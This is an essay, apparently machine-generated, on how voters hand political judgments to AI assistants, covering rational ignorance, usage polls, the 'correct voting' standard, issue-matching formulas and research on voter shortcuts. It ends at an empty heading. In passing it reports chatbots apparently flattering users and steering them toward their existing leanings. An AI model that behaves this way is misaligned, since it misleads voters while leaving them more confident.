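# How AI assistants should respond when people hand over political judgments they will not check

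## Why people hand political judgments to assistants and do not check them

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini political questions, including who is running, what a ballot measure would do and whom to vote for. A hand-off is a request for the assistant to make all or part of a political judgment for the user. Voters have long relied on the judgments of parties, newspapers and better-informed friends. An assistant can now supply judgments on every race on a ballot in a few minutes, and the user has little reason to check them.

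NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He reminded it that it had once refused to discuss politics with him. This time it replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates by criteria he chose. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but chooses a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. For the Senate race, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and did not assume she held generic Democratic positions.

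Johnson nominally kept every decision, but he let ChatGPT decide which votes and statements counted as a record on immigration, how hard to look for Anderson's record, and when to stop looking. He suspected that it was flattering him, and told NPR it was "kind of a people pleaser". But to check its work, he would have had to do much of the research he was using it to avoid.

### What an hour of checking is worth

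The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why so few people would bother to inform themselves about politics. Doing so takes time, and one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a citizen who weighs the effort against the benefit will often stay uninformed, even if she cares a good deal who wins. This is called rational ignorance, and it has nothing to do with intelligence. Someone who reads three reviews before buying a kettle may sensibly read nothing about the candidates for state treasurer.

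An hour spent checking an assistant's voting advice is worth *p* × *e* × *B*, where *p* is the chance that this one vote decides the race, *e* is the chance that the hour of checking turns a wrong vote into a right one, and *B* is the value to the voter of the better candidate winning. Suppose that in a statewide race *p* is one in a million, *B* is $10,000, and one time in ten the assistant's advice is wrong and checking would correct it. The hour is then worth a tenth of a cent. If the voter values an hour at $20, checking costs 20,000 times what it returns.

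Those numbers are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. With the same stakes and error rate, checking is worth the hour only if the chance of deciding the race exceeds one in fifty. Even in the most favorable case, where every other voter in effect tosses a fair coin, the electorate would have to be smaller than about 1,600 people. By contrast, if a tax deduction is worth $500 and the assistant is again wrong one time in ten, checking is worth $50, because the taxpayer's decision is certain to take effect. A person can therefore trust the assistant equally on both subjects and still have good reason to check only the tax answer.

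This account also implies that the trip to the polling place isn't worthwhile, yet millions of people make it. Duty and habit presumably explain much of this, and duty may get someone to vote without getting her to read the candidates' voting records. The account also leaves out other people's gains, because *B* counted only the voter's own. If the better winner is worth only $100 to each of five million residents, the total stake is $500 million and the hour of checking is worth $50. A voter who counts other people's gains as fully as her own should check. But most of the benefit goes to strangers while she does all the checking, so an assistant's designer has reason to care about accuracy well beyond what users will demand.

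Assistants have made it much faster to get answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a New York Times story that the Inquirer republished, quotes Rikki Powers, a Baltimore Democrat who spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour on this one, with Claude's help. Robert Siebelink, facing 61 candidates for governor of California, filled out his ballot in less than half an hour. Checking answers has not sped up as much, because people still have to open the sources and read them.

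People still make the checks that take little effort. Powers opened some of the links. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, used an assistant for a school board election and then ran his picks past friends who followed local politics more closely. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta libertarian who has voted in every Georgia election for 40 years, told the reporter that he felt "a bit lazy" and was not sure everything was correct. He had doubts but did little to resolve them, which is roughly what Downs would predict.

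A low-information voter knows little about the candidates, parties or measures on the ballot. These voters can still choose by using cues, which are simple signals, such as a party label or an endorsement, that take the place of detailed knowledge. The term describes people more accurately race by race than overall, because many people who can discuss the Senate race at length know little about the water district race.

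### Nobody finds out about a bad vote

Low stakes are one reason not to check. The other is that voters get almost no feedback. A taxpayer who follows bad advice may eventually get a penalty notice from the tax office, and will trust the adviser less next year. A voter sees how the winner governs but never how the loser would have governed, and she can't easily separate the winner's effect from that of the economy, the courts and everybody else in office. Her own vote almost certainly made no difference to any of it. She could therefore take poor advice from the same assistant for ten elections and have no way to notice.

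The voter does come away with a feeling about the process. Siebelink called his half hour with Claude "the most informed voting that I have ever done", and he may be right, but he would have felt much the same if Claude had misdescribed half the candidates. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher interviewed by NPR, worries that a chatbot picks out material that reinforces a user's existing leanings, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

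*Voters are using AI to fact-check* (2026), from Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections, describes a poll that weakly supports the same conclusion. Of voters who already used AI for political information, 59% trusted the answers, and trust was much lower among those who did not use it. The poll can't show that using AI increases trust, since people who trust chatbots are also more likely to use them. It does suggest that designers who rely on user complaints to find bad political answers will be slow to find them.

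### Five kinds of hand-off

How much users hand over depends on what they ask for. They hand over least when they ask for a fact, such as a registration deadline, a list of candidates, or how a senator voted on a bill. They delegate the search and the choice of source but keep the judgment. Some errors come to light, because a voter sent to the wrong polling place finds out on arrival. Omissions are harder to spot. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search on common voter questions and found no verifiable factual errors in 402 responses from January and February 2026, compared with error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. Yet ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete in 88.9% of queries. Arizona, with at least nine declared candidates and filing still open, accounted for much of that.

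Other reports are far more critical of chatbots. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author discloses that she is one of Forum AI's experts, cites a benchmark by that company in which about 90% of chatbot answers on the midterms were materially flawed. Forum AI counted partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media as flaws alongside factual errors, whereas States United checked individual claims against official sources, so both results can be true. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the election that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

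Users hand over more of the judgment when they ask for a comparison. Powers photographed his ballot and asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, and other voters asked for tables of the candidates for governor. The user still chooses the candidate, but the assistant chooses which issues to compare and what evidence to include. Candidates with little information online get less detail. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, told the Times that the current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaigns have already begun publishing material in formats that chatbots handle well. Adam Johnson mostly asked for comparisons of this kind during his evening, and Anderson's sparse immigration record shows the difficulty, since a gap in the table may mean that the candidate has no position or only that the search did not find one.

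People also ask assistants for verdicts on policies. A voter might ask whether a school bond on her ballot is a good idea. To answer, the assistant has to predict what the money will do to class sizes and property taxes, then weigh the gains against the losses, for instance by deciding how much smaller classes should count against higher rents for people without children. Evidence can inform the prediction, but it cannot settle how to weigh the effects. A user who asks for a verdict without mentioning her values has delegated both tasks, probably without noticing the second.

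When a user asks which candidate to vote for in one race, she relies on the assistant to match the candidates to her values. Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Georgia primary was the most libertarian. It resisted at first, so he told it to go by the candidates' voting histories, and it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson chose the standard and left ChatGPT to apply it, which included deciding which votes count as libertarian. A user who only asks "who should I vote for?" leaves the choice of standard to the assistant as well.

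Some requests also require the assistant to forecast how other people will vote. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced and Pratt lost, but Taylor can learn almost nothing from that result about whether the advice was good.

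Tools for matching voters to candidates existed before chatbots. A voting advice application (VAA), such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, is a questionnaire that matches a user's answers with party or candidate positions by a published rule. Anyone can inspect the rule and rerun it. A chatbot may give reasons for its recommendation, but it has no published rule that users can check this way.

People hand over the most when they ask about a whole ballot. Taylor photographed hers and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined, and she then asked it for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. Siebelink uploaded his ballot and asked for the candidates who best fitted his values. A user who does this hands over her attention as well as her choices, because she may never look at some of the races. The assistant also has to apply one short self-description to every office.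 "Liberal Democrat" narrows the field for governor considerably but does not help much in choosing between two nonpartisan candidates for a judgeship.

In one conversation, Taylor asked about a whole ballot, then for a list of sources, then about a single race. An assistant therefore has to fit each reply to the current request, even if the chat began with a different kind of question.

### How many people do this

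In the United States, fewer people use chatbots for election information than news stories might suggest. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, gives the best recent figure, which is 8% of adults. A local news report on the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), gives the details. Pew questioned 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18. Among the 427 who used chatbots for election information, 76% sought candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

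Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of adults, or some eight million people. This is the closest available estimate of how many people hand over the choice itself, but it is rough, because "how to choose" could cover advice on method as well as a request for a name. The 71% also matter, because they use the chatbot itself as their check.

*Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's June report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that in February 49% of adults used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 13% used them to get news. Both NPR stories give the 42% as a share of chatbot users, but it is a share of all adults. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) puts chatbot use for news at 11%, up from 6% in 2024. These figures don't measure how often people hand over political judgments.

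Other polls of actual use differ mainly because they asked different questions. In the May poll that Anchor Change reports, 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44% probably include very occasional users, because the question asked people for their *reason* for using chatbots this way and offered "never" as one of the answers. In Britain, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election.

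Planned use is higher than reported use. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll by Change Research of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. Fifteen percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58% said they were very unlikely to. Comparing the 15% with Pew's 8% can't show how many people followed through, because the polls covered different populations and Pew's interviews ended 16 days before election day, too early to count anyone who photographed a ballot for a chatbot in the last two weeks.

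The Change Research poll also found that only 9% of voters undecided on the congressional vote expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters. This complicates the idea that uninformed voters are the ones who rely on assistants. The undecided were less likely to seek information from any source. Age mattered more, with 21% of voters under 35 planning to use a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65.

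Many more people may see AI answers without asking for them. In the same poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results. It is unclear how often those summaries appear for election searches. During States United's tests in February, Google replaced many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links, but it still showed summaries in spot checks on other subjects.

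## Deciding what counts as a good vote

To judge whether an assistant helped somebody vote well, a designer needs a standard that a socialist and a libertarian could both meet in the same race while voting for different people, because people disagree about which candidate is best. Neither the election result nor the user's satisfaction shows whether the assistant helped the user vote well.

In *Voting Correctly*, the political scientists Lau and Redlawsk (1997) define a correct vote as the one a person would cast, given her own values, if fully informed. They offered this as a more realistic standard than classic democratic theory, which expects citizens to follow politics closely. The standard applies to the choice and not to the effort behind it, so a voter who knows almost nothing can vote correctly, by luck or by relying on a good cue, while one who has read for weeks can still get it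 wrong. A designer of AI assistants can therefore apply it to a vote based on a party label, a friend's advice or a chatbot's answer.

### Measuring correct votes

In a real election, nobody can observe how a voter would have voted with full information. Lau and Redlawsk therefore ran mock presidential campaigns, in which they could supply that information afterwards. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) describes four experiments that used this set-up with 657 adults. Each volunteer registered for a party's primary and typically had 22 minutes to learn about candidates the researchers had invented. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down a computer screen, six at a time. Clicking a label opened the details while the other labels kept scrolling past. Occasionally a twenty-second advertisement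 took over the screen. After voting in the primary, the volunteers went through a shorter general election campaign between two finalists.

In two of the experiments, the researchers then gave the volunteers all the information about two primary candidates, the one they had voted for and one rival, and asked whether they would still vote the same way. Rutgers University's profile, *Richard Lau*, adds that in four-candidate primaries the computer picked a rival with views close to those of the volunteer's choice, and that the researchers encouraged people to switch if they wanted to. In the 1997 results, about two-thirds stood by their vote. Lau and Redlawsk's later book, *How Voters Decide* (2006), puts the figure at 70%.

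That figure could be too high or too low. Close rivals are hard to compare, and a voter who picks the wrong one of two similar candidates hasn't lost much. But people may stand by a choice because they dislike admitting a mistake, and in a four-way race the test never compared their choice with the other two candidates.

Pollsters can't give every survey respondent a briefing book, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a measure that needs no second vote. Before the mock campaign, each volunteer filled in a questionnaire about her positions, her party and the groups she liked. Seven experts rated where the candidates stood on the issues. A topic counted only if the volunteer had looked it up for at least two candidates, since looking it up for one might be curiosity. Each candidate got a score from −1 to +1 on every topic that counted, and the candidate with the highest average was the correct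 choice. This calculation agreed with the volunteers' own verdicts in just over 74% of cases. If about 70% of votes are correct by each measure, the two would agree 58% of the time by chance, so the calculation does better than chance but is a rough substitute for asking people.

The researchers then applied the calculation to the American National Election Studies, long surveys of voters in presidential election years. In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (2008), Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk counted five kinds of consideration: party identification, policy positions, social groups the respondent felt close to, the candidates' personalities, and the sitting president's performance. They placed the candidates by averaging the perceptions of respondents with above-median political knowledge. For most topics, they treated a respondent's willingness to answer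 questions as a sign of how much she cared about the topic. This is a weak sign, because people also skip questions when they don't know the answer.

By this method, an average of 75.1% of voters chose correctly in the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, in line with the 75% that Lau and Redlawsk had found for 1972 to 1988. The share ranged from under 51% in 1980 to just over 85% in 2004. Guessing at random in a two-candidate race gives about 50%, so 75% is halfway between guessing and every voter choosing correctly. The rate is probably lower for voting in general, since Lau and colleagues expect fewer correct votes for lesser offices, where campaigns are quieter. Many people most want an assistant's help with those races.

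They also estimate that if everybody had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004, Democratic candidates would on average have gained about 6% of the national vote and Republicans would have lost about 8%. This could mean that voters' mistakes favored Republicans or that the measure favors Democrats, perhaps because of which questions the surveys happened to ask. Scoring an assistant against this kind of benchmark presents the same problem, since the assistant may seem slanted only because the benchmark is.

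### Matching on issues

An assistant rarely has dozens of survey answers about its user. It may have three remarks from a chat. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, work with about that much when they test Google's Gemini as a voting adviser, using the survey answers of 6,022 German voters. Their measure is congruence, meaning how closely a party's positions match the voter's, with each issue weighted by its salience, the importance the voter gives it:

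congruence = −Σ (weight × |voter position − party position|)

The survey asked people to place themselves from 1 to 11 on taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy, and to rate each issue's importance from 1 to 5. Country experts supplied the parties' positions. The gap between voter and party on each issue is weighted by the issue's importance to the voter, and the weighted gaps are added up. The party's score is the negative of that total, so perfect agreement gives the highest possible score, zero. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application, matches users with parties in a broadly similar way.

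A voter might lean toward lower taxes (4 on a scale where 11 means more services and higher taxes), want tighter immigration rules (8, where 11 is the most restrictive) and put climate policy ahead of growth (3, where 11 puts growth first). She might care most about immigration and least about taxes.

| | Weight | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
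| Immigration | 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Climate | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| **Weighted distance** | | | 26 | 31 | 21 |
| **Unweighted distance** | | | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Party A's weighted distance is 2×1 + 5×4 + 4×1 = 26. Party B's is 2×1 + 5×1 + 4×6 = 31, and Party C's is 2×4 + 5×1 + 4×2 = 21, so C is the closest match. Without the weights, A would be the closest, because it is within one point of the voter on every issue except immigration.

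Small changes can change the result. If she gives immigration a weight of 3 instead of 5, the distances become 18, 29 and 19, and A wins. A also wins if she keeps her weights but answers 6 on immigration instead of 8. If the experts had placed A one point higher on immigration, at 5, A and C would tie at 21.

Lau and colleagues found that weights hardly mattered. They calculated the correct candidate with and without weights, and the results correlated almost equally well with how warmly people felt toward the candidates (0.46 and 0.45). But they were adding up many considerations in races with two or three serious candidates, and many of those considerations presumably pointed the same way. With three issues and two parties almost level, a single weight can decide the outcome. A chat with an assistant is usually closer to the second case, so if the assistant guesses a user's priorities from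 a passing remark, that guess may decide its recommendation.

The choice of rule matters too. Atkinson and Saproza mention directional voting as an alternative, in which voters want a party on their own side of an issue and prefer one that takes that side strongly. One simple version multiplies the weight by the voter's and the party's distances from the midpoint, 6, counting distances below 6 as negative. With her original weights, the same voter then gives A a score of 32, C 14 and B 6. A wins mostly because it takes her side on climate so strongly. Neither rule is mistaken, but they measure different things she might want from a party, and a user who hears only that "C fits you best" can't know that somebody chose one of them for her.

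### Voters who take their positions from a party

The formula assumes that a voter forms her positions first and then chooses a party based on them. But when a voter says she agrees with her candidate, a single survey can't show whether she chose him for his position, liked him first and adopted his position later, or only imagines that he agrees with her.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. If people vote on policy, those who disagree with their candidate on an issue should become less likely to support him once it gets attention. They rarely did, and more often kept the candidate and adopted his view. The surveys covered several American presidential races from 1948 to 2008 and elections in Britain and the Netherlands, according to *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), a University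 of California release about the book. *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz, 2009) re-examined four cases in which publicity had seemed to make an issue weigh more heavily in people's votes. For the most part, the publicity had instead taught some people their party's position, which they then often adopted.

This makes matching partly circular. Suppose the voter in the example got her 8 on immigration from listening to Party C's leader. The match with C then reflects a loyalty she already had, and she would be wrong to take it as independent confirmation. The correct-voting measure has the same problem. Lau and colleagues gave party identification full weight as a separate consideration, so a vote for one's own party is more likely to count as correct. Even the mock-campaign test, which briefs volunteers on two candidates, can't distinguish a good first choice from one the volunteer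 has since adjusted her views to fit.

Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. In *Partisan Intoxication or Policy Voting?*, Fowler (2020) argues that much of the evidence for blind party loyalty fits policy voting equally well, and that survey experiments with hypothetical candidates favor policy voting. Rogers (2020) reanalyzed some of that evidence and found that voters respond less to candidates' positions than Fowler had concluded. He also points out that both explanations can be true.

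Experiments suggest that people give their party's position some weight without always adopting it. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a study of more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters across 24 issues. Some participants learned their leader's position, some read an argument against it, some got both and some got neither. The leader's position moved opinions, but the opposing argument moved people about as much whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed with it. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) analyzed a Danish referendum and found that party supporters who learned their party's position adopted it when it fitted their existing leanings on Europe.

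The formula gives the most weight to the issues voters care about most, but party leaders can sway voters on those issues too. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, tested this on 20 issues by telling some respondents that President Trump held a liberal position and others that he held a conservative one. On a scale from −1 (oppose) to +1 (support), the liberal cue moved Republicans who cared nothing about an issue by 0.32 and those who cared very much by 0.22, though the margins of error overlap considerably. The conservative cue had the opposite pattern, moving those who cared nothing by 0.06 and those who cared very much by 0.18. A high weight therefore offers a little protection from a leader's influence when he departs from the party's usual line, and none when he follows it.

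A view that a voter takes from a party can still be her own. Someone who shares a party's broad aims and lets it work out the details of pension law has delegated sensibly, as she might to a doctor. Her position is then evidence of her values, but weaker evidence than the formula assumes. An assistant can reasonably ask what she wants a policy to achieve before giving her position full weight. If she can't say, the match mostly shows which party she already follows.

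Lenz's findings also limit what an assistant can expect to achieve by supplying facts. Many voters lack them. For *Still Not Important Enough?*, Guntermann and Lenz asked 3,704 Americans in August 2020 where Trump and Biden stood on pandemic policy. Only 39% correctly placed Biden as more supportive than Trump of requiring masks in public, and 41% did so on closing non-essential businesses. Three of the nine possible pairs of answers counted as correct, so random answers would have scored 33%. An assistant could easily supply this information, but if Lenz is right, many users would then change their opinion of masks rather than their candidate.

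### Competence, character and record

People also vote on whether a candidate is honest, whether he can run an office and how things went the last time he ran one. Lenz found that voters respond to performance much more than to policy, so matching voters to candidates on issues alone leaves out what influences many of them most. Atkinson and Saproza, who used three issues, concede that voters have many other reasons for choosing a party.

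The idea of a correct vote can cover competence and character, because a fully informed voter would know about these as well as the candidates' positions. Lau and colleagues included them in their calculation by assuming that practically everyone wants hardworking, intelligent and trustworthy leaders, and used the average ratings of knowledgeable respondents to decide which candidates fit that description. This works tolerably well for a candidate whom people of all parties consider dishonest. But when a candidate's supporters think him honest and his opponents think him a crook, the average mainly reflects how many of each were in the sample.

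A designer could add competence to the congruence formula as another term. Party C leads Party A by 5, which equals one point on immigration at the maximum weight, so a voter who is even moderately worried about C's leader may be right to choose A. But only she can say how much that worry should count. An assistant can report that an official's audits found missing money without deciding for her that this outweighs a point on immigration.

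For many local offices, voters have little besides competence to judge. A candidate for county treasurer may have no public position on any issue the assistant uses to score candidates, and voters mostly want to know whether she can keep the accounts. An assistant that scores her on immigration because the user mentioned it will produce a precise but meaningless number.

### Strategy and other people's good

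The candidate a voter likes best is not always the one she should vote for. Claude advised Mia Taylor to vote tactically for Karen Bass for mayor of Los Angeles. An evaluator who looked only at congruence might fault that advice if Taylor's views were closer to Nithya Raman's. Lau and colleagues say that a voter's true preferences include her strategic reasons, but that in survey data a strategic vote is hard to tell apart from a mistaken one. Lau and Redlawsk repeated their analysis using how much people liked each candidate, which strategy should not affect, instead of reported votes. Their conclusions held, which suggests that strategic voting did not distort the results much.

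For a single voter the difference can be large. Suppose A, B and C are running in a race won by whoever gets the most votes, and the congruence scores measure how much the voter would like each result. She prefers C to A by 5 and A to B by 5. A vote for C could help C beat either rival, while a vote for A could help A beat B but could also make C lose. Leaving aside three-way ties, she does better to vote for A if a near-tie between A and B is more than twice as likely as a near-tie involving C. That condition is easily met if C is far behind in the polls, and she should then vote for A even though C is her best match. An evaluator can still judge such advice, but needs the voter's positions and a forecast based on the polls available at the time.

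The standard can still apply when people vote for the benefit of others, because it is based on the voter's values, which need not be selfish. A wealthy voter who wants higher taxes to pay for other people's health care can put herself at 9 on the tax scale, and the formula works as usual. It goes wrong if an assistant infers her position from her income, age or neighborhood instead of asking her, because the assistant has then replaced her values with a guess about her interests.

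### Users without settled views

Some people have no position for the formula to use. Guntermann and Lenz review decades of research in which people's policy opinions were unstable from one interview to the next and often reflected whatever the question brought to mind. A user may say 8 on immigration after reading about a crime and 6 after talking to a neighbor, and in the worked example that difference changes the winner.

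Her weights may be even less reliable. When Barber and Pope asked people how much they cared about each of 20 issues, 78% of the ratings fell in the top two of five categories. If the voter in the example calls all three issues very important, her weights are equal and A wins, although a little more thought might have shown that immigration mattered to her far more than taxes. Joshua Robison, a political scientist at Leiden University, found little sign that the importance people attach to an issue predicts what they know or learn about the candidates. Direct experience of COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made people better informed either. In Guntermann and Lenz's survey, people who had caught the virus, or whose close friends or relatives had, knew less about the candidates' positions on it than others did.

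An assistant can handle mild uncertainty by varying the voter's answers and seeing what changes. In the example, no change to the immigration weight alone can make B the winner, since B stays 10 behind C. B overtakes C only if the climate weight falls from 4 to 1. An assistant could therefore tell this voter with some confidence that B fits her poorly, and that the choice between A and C depends on how much more immigration matters to her than taxes. This is less satisfying than a name, but it shows her which answer is worth reconsidering.

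If she has no view, varying the answers won't help. Her fully informed view may depend on which facts she heard first and who framed them, so there may be no single correct vote. An assistant that explains an issue to her, asks for her position and then matches her with a party may have produced the position it is matching. She would then score well on congruence, but so would a user whom a slanted explanation had pushed the other way.

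### Which requests an evaluator can judge this way

An evaluator can check factual answers, such as a registration deadline or a list of candidates, against an official source without deciding what counts as a good vote. To evaluate a comparison of candidates, the evaluator can borrow the mock-campaign test, in which people choose after reading the assistant's comparison, then see all the information about the candidates and can switch. Counting the switches should reveal omissions that a fact-check would miss, provided they would have changed somebody's vote.

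Recommendations are easiest to judge when the user has stated her positions and priorities and the candidates have documented records. Chris Johnson's request for the most libertarian candidate for governor of Georgia comes close to this, since somebody else could look up the same voting records and argue about whether ChatGPT had applied his standard properly. Recommendations in a nonpartisan judicial race are harder to judge. The user may have firm values, but if nobody has recorded how the candidates differ, an evaluator can't work out the correct vote any better than the assistant can.

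Parties may not have taken positions on a ballot measure, but the correct vote is still the one the user would cast if she knew its effects. If she has said how she weighs, say, smaller classes against higher rents, an evaluator can check whether the assistant's recommendation follows from her priorities and a defensible forecast. If experts disagree about the forecast, either yes or no may be acceptable.

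When a user photographs her ballot and asks whom to vote for without saying anything about herself, the standard can't be used to grade the names in the reply, because one of the two things it requires, her values, is missing. An evaluator can check only whether the assistant noticed this and asked about her values, or made them up.

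## How well voters' own shortcuts work, and when they mislead

A voter who gets no answer from an assistant will often vote anyway. She may go by the party label, an endorsement she remembers or a name she has seen on lawn signs. An assistant helps her only if its answer is better than the shortcut she would have used.

Voters' own shortcuts are sometimes hard to improve on. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, reports interviews with 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008. Only 10.3% of the Democrats and Republicans had voted against their party's candidate for president. On Proposition 7, a ballot measure about renewable energy, 26.4% had voted against the preference they stated at the start of the interview. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because party identification is closer to a vote for president than a general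 view on energy is to a vote on one measure. But the ballot gave voters a usable cue for president and nothing similar for Proposition 7.

### A shortcut that worked

In 1988, Californians voted on five competing car insurance initiatives. They were complicated, and neither major party had adopted any of them. The insurance industry ran a $60 million campaign, then the most expensive in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*. The industry channeled some of its money through groups that looked like consumer organizations.

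Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Los Angeles voters to find out whether a simple cue could make up for not knowing the details. He asked them which initiatives would introduce particular policies, such as no-fault insurance or discounts for good drivers, and where the insurance industry stood. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the votes of three groups differed from those of voters who knew both the policies and the industry's position.

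| Initiative | Knew the industry's position but few policies | Knew the policies but not the industry's position | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (trial lawyers' plan) | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 (a dissident insurer's plan) | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 103 (Ralph Nader's plan) | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 (the industry's no-fault plan) | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 (limits on lawyers' fees) | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

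Voters who knew little beyond the industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed group. Those who did well on the policy questions but didn't know the industry's position voted less like that group on every initiative. Knowing the industry's position helped because its interests were obvious. A driver who wanted lower premiums could assume that insurers would oppose anything likely to cut their income, and voters who knew the industry's position tended to vote the other way.

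The match was less close than the table suggests, because Lupia's scoring gave credit for leaving a wrong option blank. About half of people answering at random would have counted as well informed. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, low-knowledge voters who had the cue differ from the best-informed group by 3 to 8 points, and those without it by 11 to 36. The cue still makes a large difference, though voters who knew it may also have been more attentive in other ways.

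Los Angeles was also a favorable place for Lupia's survey, because the insurance industry's advertising had worked badly there. In early returns, the Los Angeles Times found more than 60% support in Los Angeles for Proposition 103, the plan of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, while most other counties were voting against it. The newspaper credited the industry's advertising with persuading many voters outside the Los Angeles area that the measure might raise their rates.

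He compared voters with one another. Burnett and colleagues compared people's votes with their own preferences, using Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025, with no limit on how much bills could rise. Interviewers first asked people whether they favored a substantial increase in renewable power even if it raised rates. About eight minutes later, they asked how people had voted. They also tested whether voters knew two facts about the measure and whether they knew that gas and electric companies opposed it.

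As Lupia would have predicted, voters who knew the companies' position voted much like those who knew the facts. But neither group was better at voting in line with their stated preferences than people who knew neither the position nor the facts. Burnett and colleagues concluded that neither kind of knowledge had helped.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Only about 17 of the 717 voters in the main analysis (2.4%) answered all three questions correctly, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A supporter of renewable energy could also have had good reasons to reject this measure, as several environmental groups did. More educated and politically knowledgeable voters were more likely to vote no, which suggests that some of the apparent mistakes were informed judgments. But the survey does reveal a gap in Lupia's argument, because if well-informed voters don't reliably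 vote for what they want, matching their votes is weak evidence that a shortcut works.

Lupia's case for shortcuts was conditional from the beginning. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia 1991) combined a mathematical model of voting on a single proposal with laboratory experiments and the insurance survey. He found that people can vote as they would with full information if they can take cues from credible participants in the campaign. Without such cues, even perfectly rational voters can choose the outcome they like least.

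### Shortcuts help those who already know politics

Lau and Redlawsk ran mock presidential campaigns on a computer that recorded everything the volunteers looked at. They studied five shortcuts: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements from interest groups, standing in the polls, and appearance. They counted a volunteer as relying on a shortcut if she looked for it early and often.

Nearly everyone used all five shortcuts at least a little, and 43% of the items people opened belonged to one of them. Random clicking would have produced about the same percentage, so the figure mostly reflects how common such items are in a campaign. People relied on all five much less when the same kind of information was in a fixed table than when it scrolled past them. This suggests that voters use shortcuts partly because campaigns make other information hard to find again.

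Lau and Redlawsk analyzed 254 votes in mock primaries with two or four candidates to see whether the shortcuts led to better votes. They combined reliance on party, ideology and endorsements into one measure and tested whether it predicted which votes were correct by their calculation. Heavy reliance on these shortcuts raised the chance of a correct vote by about 20 percentage points for the most politically sophisticated volunteers, but lowered it by almost 21 points for the least sophisticated. Sophistication did little good without much use of the shortcuts.

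Novices who relied heavily on shortcuts did worse, even though the scoring should have favored them. It counted only topics the volunteer had looked up, so someone who looked mostly at endorsements was judged mostly on endorsements. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use shortcuts, so the novices who relied on them may have been more confused to begin with.

A simple calculation shows how the same cue can help one group and hurt another. Suppose that a cue, read properly, identifies the correct candidate with probability *q*, and that a share *m* of voters read it backwards, for example by assuming that a taxpayers' association wants more public spending. In a two-candidate race, the share who vote correctly is then

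(1 − *m*) × *q* + *m* × (1 − *q*)

If every voter understands and follows a cue that is right 90% of the time, the group gets 90% of its votes right. If a quarter of them read it backwards, that falls to 70%, and if half do, it falls to 50%, which is no better than chance. If these voters would have got 60% right without the cue, it does harm once more than 37.5% of them misread it. Real misreadings are usually less complete than this, but an accurate endorsement can, for the same reason, mislead someone who doesn't recognize the endorser. Lau and Redlawsk warned that giving voters more cues would mainly help those who were already interested and knowledgeable.

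### Politicians who break with their party

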